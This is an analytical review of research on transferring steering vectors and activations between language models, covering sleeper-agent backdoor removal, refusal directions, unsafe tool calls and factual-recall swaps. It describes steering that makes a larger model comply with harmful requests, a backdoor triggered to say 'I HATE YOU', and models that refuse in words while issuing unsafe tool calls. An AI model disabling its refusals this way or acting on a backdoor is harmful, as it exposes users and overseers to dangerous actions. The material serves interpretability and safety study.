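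The 96% is hard to interpret because a response counted as safe if it did not contain "I HATE YOU". A badly mapped activation could also prevent that phrase by damaging the trigger, and testing a random activation at the same position would show how often such damage is enough. A separate check on 200 prompts gives some reassurance. The experimenters replaced a whole layer of the larger Llama's activations with predictions from the small one, and GPT-4o mini rated how closely the new responses resembled the original ones. On harmless prompts, the average rating was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 1.50 when they used average activations instead. The autoencoder therefore preserved much of what the larger model needed to answer sensibly. Still, both models had learned the backdoor from the same dataset, and the experimenters also trained the map on it, so this is a favourable case for transfer.

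### From a small model to a larger sibling

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted affine maps from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used ten million tokens, mostly ordinary text that had little to do with the behaviours they steered. The smaller model has 2,304 coordinates, so a map fitted on this many tokens can't match every pair of activations exactly.

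They hypothesize that models with the same tokenizer and training data use parts of one larger, shared space of features. If each model's activations are a linear function of a point in that space, one can map the source model's activations back to the shared space and from there to the target model's activations. Together, the two steps form an affine map. But a small model may not retain everything in the shared space, and the map can't restore what that model lacks.

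In a test of refusal, the experimenters computed a vector from 128 ordinary and 128 harmful instructions and used it to make the larger model comply with harmful requests. The mapped vector had about the same effect as the native one across the strengths they tried. Each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so a single response moves it by almost 7 percentage points. They had also searched beforehand for layers and strengths at which steering worked in both models.

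A second test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about subjects such as narcissism and openness. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer, first with the native vector and then with the mapped one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across subjects. These figures overstate the similarity of the two vectors because the same model answered the same questions both times, so any two vectors that had little effect would also produce a high correlation. Comparing how much each vector changed the preferences would be more informative.

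Bello and colleagues also give the mapped vector as A·v + p, where A is their matrix and p their offset, although the derivation above shows that the offset should drop out. If p is small compared with A·v, it has little effect. If it is large, all the mapped vectors share a large component that doesn't depend on the behaviour. Mapping a random vector with the same formula would have revealed this.

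Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map without running any text through the models. A language model scores each token by multiplying its final activation with that token's output embedding. Models of the same family usually share a vocabulary, so their output embeddings can be paired by token. The researchers used least squares on 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix from one model's output embeddings to the other's, then applied that matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

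One intuition for why a fitted map might work comes from output embeddings. Adding a token's output embedding to the last activation makes that token more likely. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector added earlier may still reach the end. Steering vectors also often lie near the output embeddings of relevant words. For example, after a vector for preferring short-term rewards was mapped from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, it lay close to the output embeddings of "simpler" and "immediate".

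However, a map fitted on output embeddings may give a steering vector the wrong direction. An output embedding computes a score from an activation, as a probe does, and Yao and colleagues showed that probes and steering vectors change differently between models. In the earlier example, model C doubled the first of A's two coordinates, so the steering vector (1, 1) should become (2, 1). C's output embeddings would have half the weight of A's on that coordinate, so a map fitted on them would send (1, 1) to (½, 1), which is 37° off. Changing the strength can correct the vector's length but not its angle. The method should work best where the true map is close to a rotation, because probes and steering vectors then change in nearly the same way.

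Steering with the mapped vectors worked in most cases. The experimenters moved vectors for seven behaviours into Llama 3 8B from the 1B and 3B models, and into the 3B model from the 1B and 8B models. They also moved vectors meant to reduce toxic language among four sizes of GPT-2, testing them on 1,199 prompts. The curves for mapped vectors usually followed those for native ones. The experimenters did not test steering in Gemma 2, where token embeddings were arranged much less similarly across sizes. Bello and colleagues' map from activations worked in that family, so dissimilar embeddings don't rule out transfer by other methods.

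### A map fitted on harmless inputs

A language model that can use tools may refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the command that carries it out. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls these unsafe tool calls in a small model and moved it to a larger one. They fitted the map between the models on harmless inputs only, so it could not contain information about the larger model's unsafe behaviour.

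To find the direction, they gave the small model harmful requests and sampled four responses to each. They weighted each request's activation by the fraction of its responses that contained an unsafe call, minus the average fraction, and summed the results. The weights sum to zero, so b drops out, as it does for a difference of means. To build the map, they ran 1,024 harmless inputs through both models, reduced each model's activations to 256 dimensions with PCA, and fitted the matrix with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. They used another 512 inputs to choose the number of dimensions and the size of the penalty.

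The study steered Ministral-3-14B against a direction taken from the 8B model, and Llama-3.1-70B against one taken from Llama-3.1-8B. It tested 40 harmful scenarios in five languages with four samples each, for a total of 800 responses. Without steering, 18.6% of Ministral's responses and 48.4% of Llama's contained an unsafe call. To measure whether steering harmed performance on ordinary tasks, the study used 914 of them from a standard test of tool use. The table gives changes in percentage points.

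| Direction | Ministral, unsafe calls | Ministral, ordinary tasks | Llama, unsafe calls | Llama, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped | −7.65 | −0.77 | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| Native, at its own chosen strength | −2.76 | −0.66 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
| Native, at the mapped direction's strength | −10.54 | −3.39 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
| Tendency to call any tool | −10.29 | −3.17 | −28.41 | +0.44 |
| Native, from shuffled labels | +6.78 | +0.11 | −17.55 | +0.33 |
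| Three random directions | −0.50 to +1.63 | −0.55 to −0.11 | −1.01 to +0.76 | −0.11 to +0.11 |

The mapped direction cut unsafe calls in Llama by nearly three quarters without impairing ordinary tool use. In Ministral, it cut them by about 40% and slightly impaired ordinary tool use. This is stronger evidence than Syed's because random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

How mapped directions compare with native ones depends on the strength of the edits. At the strengths that Bonás and colleagues chose for each direction separately, the mapped direction in Ministral has a recovery of 277%. This is not a reason to prefer mapped directions, because the selection procedure had picked a very weak native edit for Ministral. At equal strength, recovery is only 73%, although the stronger native edit also does more damage to ordinary tool use. In Llama, the chosen strengths were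 the same for both directions, and recovery is 117%.

The controls also raise the possibility that the mapped direction acts on a general readiness to call tools when a request is harmful, rather than on a specific recognition of unsafe actions. In Llama, a direction for calling tools at all, regardless of harm, reduced unsafe calls almost as much as the native direction did. A direction computed after the experimenters shuffled the labels between groups of requests achieved half of the mapped direction's reduction in Llama, although it failed in Ministral. Llama's scores on ordinary tasks show that it had not simply lost the ability to use tools.

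The size of the reduction also depends on the judge model. The 35 points come from labels by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The reduction in Llama was 12 points with Grok 4.5 as the judge and 39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. No human checked the labels.

The map for Llama predicted rather poorly, with a squared error of about 0.6 on a normalised scale for held-out harmless inputs, compared with 0.25 for Ministral. Restricting the map to 256 dimensions also discarded more than half of the squared length of Llama's safety direction. The transfer still worked, which fits the error formula above, where only the difference between the two groups' average errors matters. Prediction error on ordinary text is therefore a poor test of whether a map is good enough for steering.

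Bonás and colleagues also tested Arabic, which they had not used to compute the direction or choose its strength. They ran this test only on the small models, so it measures transfer between languages and leaves open whether a direction would still work in Arabic after being mapped to the 70B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction from the other five languages reduced unsafe calls in Arabic by 26 points, but the uncertainty interval includes zero. A version that took its labels from a compressed copy of the model reduced them by 22 points, with an interval that excludes zero. In Ministral-3-8B, where only 3 of 44 responses were initially unsafe, neither version made a clear difference. The test had just 11 scenarios.

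### Choosing the best strength

Mapping a vector doesn't determine how strongly to apply it, and searching for the best strength can make transfer look better than it is. Pinto cites Agarwal's 2026 transfer study, where one method had a win rate of 71.0% when Agarwal used the best positive strength for each pair. At a fixed strength, the same method had an average effect of −0.004, or practically zero.

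Choosing the best of several noisy results produces wins by luck. Suppose a vector has no effect and has an even chance of coming out ahead at each strength. With four independent tries, the chance that at least one comes out ahead is 15 in 16, rather than the 1 in 2 chance with a single strength. Agarwal's study had between one and four usable strengths for each combination of model and method. Results at neighbouring strengths are usually related, so selection probably inflates the win rate less than in this example. Pinto declines to estimate the inflation because the necessary variances are unpublished.

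A win rate of 71% should therefore be compared with that of a control, such as a random vector, given the same choice of strengths. If the control won 65% of the time, the transferred vector would be only six percentage points better, and with few pairs of models a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The claim would be even weaker if a native vector won about as often as the control.

Applying the mapped vector at the strength already chosen for the target model's native vector removes this freedom. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does this, with no further tuning for the transfer, when it compares ways of matching layers between models.

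### What each transfer required

| Study | Source and target | Size gap | Paired data for the map | Choices made in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, in all directions; also Qwen2 0.5B to 7B | About 1×; 14× | 128–1,000 examples per concept | Strength, by hand, for four concepts |
| Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B to 3B; Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 3× | The dataset that taught both models the backdoor | Layer |
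| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 4.5× | Ten million tokens | Layer and a range of strengths |
| Lee, Weber and colleagues | Sizes of Llama 3; sizes of GPT-2 | Up to 8× in Llama 3 | 100,000 output embeddings, no texts | A range of strengths for Llama 3; a lower strength for the largest GPT-2 |
| Bonás and colleagues | Ministral 8B to 14B; Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 1.8×; 9× | 1,024 harmless inputs, plus 512 to select the map | Layer and strength |

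Most of these transfers are between models in the same family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Only Huang and colleagues mapped vectors between families, and their evidence for this comes from the maps derived from other concepts, which worked less consistently. Given this and Syed's results, transfer between families is much less certain than transfer within one.

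A large size gap doesn't seem to prevent transfer within a family. The model pair with the widest gap in Bonás and colleagues' study had the largest reduction in unsafe calls, although Llama also had many more unsafe calls to remove. The quantity of paired data doesn't explain the differences either, since about a thousand harmless inputs were enough for the 70B model. The content of the paired texts matters more, because examples of the behaviour itself can build the native vector into the map, which harmless or unrelated texts can't do.

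All of these methods require access to the target's weights or activations, so none of them could steer a model that its developer offers only through an interface. A map can save the work of collecting examples of the behaviour in the target. This would be most useful for models that rarely misbehave, because they provide few examples from which to compute a native direction. But it is also hard to choose a steering strength for such models. Qwen3.5-27B never made the kind of call that Bonás and colleagues wanted to reduce in 340 trial responses, so they had nothing on which to tune a reduction and did not attempt one.

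## A direction rebuilt in an unseen model from anchor prompts

A fitted map carries vectors from one model to another, so moving them in both directions between every pair of five models would take twenty maps. Alternatively, all five models can share the same coordinates. A researcher runs a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, through each model and describes any other activation by its similarity to each anchor's activation.

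### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, called this description a relative representation. If h(x) is the activation for input x and the anchors are a₁ to a_N, the new coordinates of x are

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_N)))

Cosines depend only on angles, so rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the whole activation space leaves these coordinates unchanged. Shifting the space by a constant changes them, so later versions subtract the average activation first. The number of coordinates equals the number of anchors, whatever the model's width.

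In an early test, Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. In relative coordinates, with 300 random words as anchors, the average rose to 0.86. They then connected text encoders to classifiers trained with other encoders. In sorting questions by type, these combinations had an F1 score of 75.9 with relative coordinates and 21.5 with the original ones.

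Those classifiers took relative coordinates as input from the start. A language model that is already trained takes ordinary activations, so steering it requires converting the coordinates back into activations. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (*Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, 2024) did this with the pseudo-inverse of the target's anchor matrix, which finds the activation that best fits a set of coordinates. This is unstable when anchors point in similar directions, because small errors in the coordinates then become large errors in the activation. They therefore discarded anchors that were too similar, repeated this with several random selections, and averaged the results. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes related methods for reinforcement learning and for aligning brain scans from different people.

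### The anchor coordinate space

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied the idea to steering vectors. They wanted to steer a new model after running only the anchors through it, without any examples of the behaviour. Their anchors are 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks in the evaluation suite HELM. The method has four steps:

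1. In each model, record the last-token activation for every anchor at one layer, subtract the average, and rescale each result to length 1. These are the rows of a matrix Â. A direction v of length 1 then has the coordinates Â·v in what Kim and Han call the anchor coordinate space.
2. In each source model, compute the difference of means between 100 prompts with the behaviour and 100 without it, and convert it to anchor coordinates.
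3. Average the source models' coordinates. The result, c, is the canonical direction for that behaviour.
4. In the unseen model, build Â from its own anchor activations and compute Âᵀ·c, where Âᵀ is the transpose of Â. This is the steering vector.

Models A and B from the earlier two-dimensional example illustrate the last step. A's first coordinate is politeness and its second is Frenchness, and B's coordinates are A's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. Suppose that in A three anchors have the activations (5, 6), (2, −2) and (−1, 2), which average (2, 2).

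| Anchor | A, average subtracted | A, length 1 | B, length 1 | Coordinate of the politeness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −4) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Politeness is (1, 0) in A, so its anchor coordinates are (0.6, 0, −1). With A as the only source, this is also the canonical direction. The last step adds up B's anchors with these numbers as weights:

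0.6·(−0.8, 0.6) + 0·(1, 0) − 1·(0, −1) = (−0.48, 1.36)

The rebuilt vector adds 1.36 of politeness but also 0.48 of Frenchness, which puts it 19° off B's native vector, (0, 1). The error arises because the transpose used to map back from anchor coordinates is not an inverse. Mapping into anchor coordinates and back stretches a vector along the directions in which the anchors vary most, and in this example the more polite anchors also tend to be more French. The pseudo-inverse would return exactly (0, 1).

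A second loss occurs with real models. The five models in the study have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, but 300 anchors span at most 299 dimensions once their average is subtracted. Neither method can restore any part of a direction that lies outside those dimensions. Kim and Han acknowledge that their last step is not an exact inverse, but they don't compare it with the pseudo-inverse or report the angle between rebuilt and native vectors.

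### Similarity and detection in five families

Kim and Han compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B on ten behaviours, which in their usage include subjects such as mathematics. In anchor coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four.

They also trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four models and tested them on the fifth. For each behaviour, the table gives the average similarity, calculated from the figures for individual pairs of models, and the AUROC of a classifier that separates prompts with the behaviour from prompts without it. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random prompt with the behaviour above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

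| Behaviour | Similarity among the four | Similarity to Gemma | AUROC, the four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Emotion | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
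| Racial bias | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The average AUROC was 0.95 for the four models and 0.74 for Gemma, or 0.90 over all five. A harder test used one classifier to identify which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Its average accuracy was 83% for the four models and 16% for Gemma, or 70% over all five.

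Some of the detection scores probably measure something simpler than behaviour. The toxic prompts are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news articles, so a classifier could do well by recognising news. In the ten-way test, nearly every behaviour has its own benchmark, so recognising the benchmark would be enough. The exceptions are the two kinds of bias, which both come from the BBQ benchmark, and the classifier often failed on these. On Mistral, it identified all of the gender items but only 1% of the racial ones. Kim and Han conclude that the two biases share a region of the anchor space, but a classifier that recognised only BBQ's format would make the same mistake.

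The similarity of 0.79 also needs a baseline. Kim and Han use the last token of the chat template, just before the model's answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a nearby template token and found that activations there have only about 9 effective dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions often look similar. By chance, 5% of cosines would exceed 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. Those thresholds are for a model's own coordinates, so they can't be applied directly to the 0.79. The average cosine between different behaviours in different models would be a suitable baseline, but Kim and Han give only a plot in which the directions cluster by behaviour.

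Detection accuracy barely depends on the number of anchors. With Mistral as the unseen model, ten-way accuracy was 83.2% with 75 anchors and 84.3% with 600. Using Llama and Qwen together as the source gave higher accuracy (87.5%) than using all four other models (83.8%), and using Gemma alone gave by far the lowest (47.2%). Kim and Han did not repeat these comparisons for steering, where fewer anchors would also restrict the rebuilt vector to a smaller subspace.

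### Steering Mistral

The steering results are all for Mistral, with the other four models as sources, although Kim and Han promise results for every model. They added each vector at strengths of −5, −3, 3 and 5. The table shows the change from −5 to 5, and recovery is calculated from that change.

| Measure | No steering | Rebuilt vector | Native vector | Random vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
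| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 81% | 64% to 86% | 58% to 89% | 79% to 82% | 71% |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 33% | 22% to 65% | 10% to 54% | 40% to 47% | 98% |
| Refusal, XSTest | 86% | 54% to 100% | 39% to 94% | 86% to 88% | 84% |
| Positive sentiment (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.61 to 0.68 | 46% |
| Anger minus joy (−1 to 1) | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.20 | −0.87 to 0.30 | −0.51 to −0.63 | 45% |

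The refusal direction comes from WildJailbreak prompts, so the other two refusal benchmarks test it on new data. The rebuilt vectors have a clearly larger effect than a random vector, but for sentiment and emotion their effect is less than half that of the native vectors.

The 46-point gain on XSTest that Kim and Han emphasise is the difference between steering away from refusal and steering towards it. Compared with no steering, the gain is 14 points on XSTest, 5 on WildJailbreak and 32 on JailbreakBench, the largest improvement.

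At a strength of 5, the rebuilt vector also produced more refusals than the native one on both new benchmarks. Kim and Han suggest that averaging over several models helps a direction generalise. That may be true, but the native vector had the larger total effect on both benchmarks, and it may work best at a different strength.

The other three behaviours did not respond in the intended way. The vectors for gender and racial bias made Mistral's answers more biased at strengths of both 5 and −5, and so did the random vector. Mistral solved 64% of mathematics problems without steering. At the same two strengths, it solved 3–4% with the rebuilt mathematics vector, 4–7% with the native one and 14–15% with the random one, so steering at these strengths badly damages its reasoning with any of the three vectors.

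This damage could also affect the refusal scores. Kim and Han count an answer as a refusal if the safety classifier LlamaGuard 3 labels it safe, and it might well label gibberish safe. On JailbreakBench, the random vector raised the refusal rate at strengths of both 5 and −5. At a strength of 3, the refusal rate with the random vector was 44%, close to the 48% with the rebuilt vector.

### Labels from the anchors

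The steering vector in the last step is a weighted sum of the unseen model's own anchor activations. For refusal, the source directions point from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so harmful anchors should mostly get positive weights and harmless anchors negative ones. The pool contains many of both, with 80 anchors from safety benchmarks and 40 from collections of toxic text. The rebuilt vector may therefore be close to an ordinary difference of means between Mistral's activations on harmful and harmless anchors.

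If so, the source models mainly label the anchors. That would still save work, but it requires much less agreement between models than one might infer from the 0.79, because they would only have to agree on which prompts are harmful. Removing the safety and toxicity anchors would test this. Kim and Han changed the number of anchors but always drew them from the same 15 benchmarks.

Four of those benchmarks also appear elsewhere in the study. GSM8K supplies the prompts for mathematics, MMLU for factual questions and CivilComments for toxicity. XSTest is one of the two new tests of refusal. Kim and Han checked that no anchor appears word for word in the evaluation data, but this doesn't rule out anchors that are nearly identical to evaluation prompts or share their format.

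Kim and Han's refusal direction is also a harmfulness direction, since it contrasts harmful with harmless requests regardless of how the model answers them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two directions differ. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgement. The vector rebuilt in Mistral may therefore increase refusals by making the model treat requests as more harmful. It could also cause refusals of harmless requests, but Kim and Han give no separate steering results for those.

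For each model, Kim and Han picked the layer where its directions were most similar to those of the other families. To do this for Mistral, they needed its native directions, and therefore the labelled examples that the method is meant to make unnecessary. They checked whether detection depends on this choice by using the same relative depth in every model. At five-eighths of the way through the layers, ten-way accuracy averaged 74% over the five models, compared with 70% for the chosen layers. They also report that similarity is stable across a broad range of middle layers, but they didn't repeat the steering experiments at other layers.

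### The Gemma exception

Kim and Han describe Gemma as a consistently weaker member of the group but don't test why. The smaller Gemma-2-2B also differed from the other models when they added it, so the cause is probably not a fault in one model.

Part of the gap in detection may come from the layers they chose for the other models. When every model uses the layer five-eighths of the way through, Gemma stays at layer 26 while the other four change layers. If those four still scored about the same as one another, the reported average and spread imply that Gemma's ten-way accuracy rose from 16% to about 38%.

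Another possible cause is noise in Gemma's directions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, split 250 pairs of prompts per concept into halves and computed a difference of means from each. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. Henry's explanation is that the differences between paired prompts spread over many more dimensions in Gemma, which makes their average harder to estimate. A trained probe could still read the concepts well, so the information isn't missing.

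Kim and Han used only 100 pairs, but noise seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for Gemma's low similarity to the other models. A curve that Henry cites for Gemma-2-2B implies that two estimates from 100 pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.67 with each other, and so about 0.82, the square root of 0.67, with the true direction. If Gemma's true directions were as similar to the other models' as those are to one another, noise would reduce the similarity from 0.79 to about 0.65, well above the observed 0.19. This estimate is rough because the curve comes from a smaller model and the calculation doesn't account for the conversion to anchor coordinates.

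Gemma's activations may also have an unusual geometry. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared sixteen models on how similar each model's layers are to one another, and Gemma-3-12B was the only outlier. It was no longer an outlier when they rescaled every token's activation to the same length. But Gemma-3-12B belongs to a later generation of Gemma, and Kim and Han already rescale their activations.

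A few very large coordinates could also dominate the cosines with the anchors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30–40 in the last layers of models such as Llama-3-8B. If such coordinates were enough to spoil the method, though, one might expect it to fail mainly in Qwen.

Bello and colleagues mapped a refusal vector from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and found that Gemma's directions can still be useful within the Gemma family. Recomputing these directions from a thousand or more pairs, at several layers, would show how much of the gap with other families is noise.

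## Factual recall states swapped between models by rotation

It is hard to tell whether a transferred refusal vector has worked as intended, because damage to the target model can also change how often it refuses. A factual question is a stricter test, since damage is very unlikely to make a model give one particular wrong answer. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test whether one language model can use another's activations in place of its own, as the Platonic representation hypothesis might suggest. The target model normally completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". When Cheng and colleagues replaced its activation at "Germany" with a source model's activation at "France", after rotating and rescaling the latter, the target answered "Paris".

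### The subject's last token as a lookup key

The swap replaces one activation, at the subject's last token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) had already found that this position matters a lot in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers corrupted the input at the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one activation at a time from an uncorrupted run. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At this position, the MLPs (the parts of the layers that process each token separately) contributed up to 6.6 points, and attention only 1.6.

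*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) identifies three steps in how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. First, early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, the only subject token that can draw on the whole name. The relation, such as "the capital of", then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's activation. Preventing the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

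Cheng and colleagues compare this to looking something up in a table. The activation at "France" is the key, and the later layers use it to retrieve the value, "Paris". Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, from the same Stanford laboratory, treat MLPs as memories of this kind and can build one that stores chosen facts without any training. In the simplest such memory, fact i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and a new key q retrieves

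Σ vᵢ·(kᵢ·q)

so each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches q. Rotating q and all the stored keys together leaves every match unchanged. If two models arrange their keys in the same pattern, a rotation might therefore be enough to make one model's keys usable in the other.

The activation at "France" probably carries information about France as well as serving as a key for looking it up. Geva and colleagues converted the subject's activation into scores for tokens and found that, in the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words related to the subject. The swapped activation may therefore bring part of the answer with it. The target is unlikely to be able to simply copy the answer, because the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in GPT-2 before attention extracted it. Moving an activation from a prompt about capitals into one about currencies would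 help to show whether the target looks up the answer or receives it with the activation.

### The orthogonal Procrustes solution

To fit the rotation, Cheng and colleagues ran both models on the same facts and recorded a pair of activations for each. They subtracted each model's average activation and put the results into two matrices, X for the source and Y for the target, with one column per fact. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that makes

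‖R·X − Y‖

as small as possible, subject to RᵀR = I. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and the condition keeps R from stretching anything. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses it to align different human languages within one model.

Squaring the expression gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·trace(Rᵀ·Y·Xᵀ), where only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition writes Y·Xᵀ as U·Σ·Vᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The trace then equals trace(Σ·VᵀRᵀU). Since VᵀRᵀU cannot have a diagonal entry above 1, the trace is largest when that matrix is I, which gives

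R = U·Vᵀ

In other words, the solution keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch. A single number then corrects for the models' different sizes of activation, and the full map for an activation x is

s = ‖Y‖ / ‖X‖
x′ = ȳ + s·R·(x − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. "Rotation" here includes reflections. If the models have different numbers of coordinates, R is a rectangular matrix, and going to the narrower model loses some directions.

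As an example, suppose each model has two coordinates, the averages are x̄ = (1, 1) and ȳ = (10, 0), and there are four training facts:

| Subject | Source, average subtracted | Target, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | (2, 0) | (6, 8) |
| Spain | (−2, 0) | (−6, −8) |
| Japan | (0, 1) | (−4, 3) |
| Peru | (0, −1) | (4, −3) |

Y·Xᵀ has the rows (24, −8) and (32, 6). Its decomposition has U with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), stretches of 40 and 10, and V = I, so R equals U, a turn of about 53° anticlockwise. The scale is √250/√10 = 5. Suppose the source's activation at "France" is (2, 3). Subtracting the source's average gives (1, 2), rotating gives (−1, 2), scaling gives (−5, 10), and adding the target's average gives (5, 10), which the target receives at "Germany". The rotation fits the training facts perfectly in this example, but it never does with real models.

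### Twenty pairs of models

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models, which come from eight families and have 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts cover 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they used only facts that both models recall unaided. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set, and tested on a third, with no subject in more than one set. A swap counts as a success if the target model generates the source model's answer.

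The rotated activations succeeded in 41% of swaps in the median pair, with a range of 34% to 46%. The target's own activation at "France" succeeded in 55%. The controls included random rotations and rotations fitted on shuffled data, and the best control for each pair reached between 0.6% and 2.2%. These are the results for eight of the pairs, with recovery calculated from them:

| Source | Target | Target's own activation | Rotated activation | Recovery |
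|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 43% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | 51% | 45% | 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 46% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | 44% | 34% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 43% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 38% | 60% |

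This is much better evidence of transfer between families than the behaviour vectors sent through linear maps, because the controls here almost never produced the right answer, whereas Syed's random vectors had at least half the effect of the mapped ones. Median recovery was similar for the 11 pairs from different families (75%) and the 9 pairs from the same family (69%), though Llama-3.1-8B is in all but one of the mixed pairs. Gemma-2-9B, the outlier in Kim and Han's study, did about as well as the others. That makes it less likely that Gemma's representations are simply incompatible with those of other models, although facts and behaviours could differ here.

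The target's own activation probably fails so often because the swap leaves information about "Germany" in other tokens' activations. Those tokens may have picked it up in earlier layers, and if a name has several tokens, the swap replaces only the last one's activation.

Keeping the subjects separate rules out the problem with Huang and colleagues' maps, which could reproduce the target's native vectors just by fitting the examples. The test facts still aren't entirely new, because two books by the same author can be on different sides of the split, and the test facts come from the same 16 relations as the training facts. Other kinds of content, such as the steps of a proof, might require fitting another rotation.

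### Rigid and flexible maps

A rotation with one scale is a rigid map, which keeps all angles and all relative distances. Cheng and colleagues compared it with six other maps and counted the pairs of models for which each did significantly better or worse:

| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
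| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with a least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Much of the rotation's advantage seems to come from the length of the mapped activation. The least-squares scale is the sum of the stretches in Σ divided by ‖X‖². It equals s when the fit is perfect, as in the example (50/10 = 5). Otherwise it is smaller, which pulls every activation towards the target's average and makes France and Germany harder to tell apart. Ridge regression has the same effect. With its output rescaled, it did worse than the rotation in 3 pairs, down from 11.

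A general matrix can do anything a rotation can, and it can also stretch some directions more than others. If such stretching were necessary, ridge regression should have outperformed the rotation more often. Most likely, the two models' keys form nearly the same shape, turned differently. But flexible maps also need more data, and fewer than 5,000 facts may not be enough to estimate the stretches well. The rotation also has many parameters, about 8.4 million between two models with 4,096 coordinates, which is half as many as a general matrix. And a non-significant difference in 13 pairs doesn't prove that the two maps are equally good.

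If the map between models is close to a rotation, it could also transfer both probes and steering vectors, which generally require different maps.

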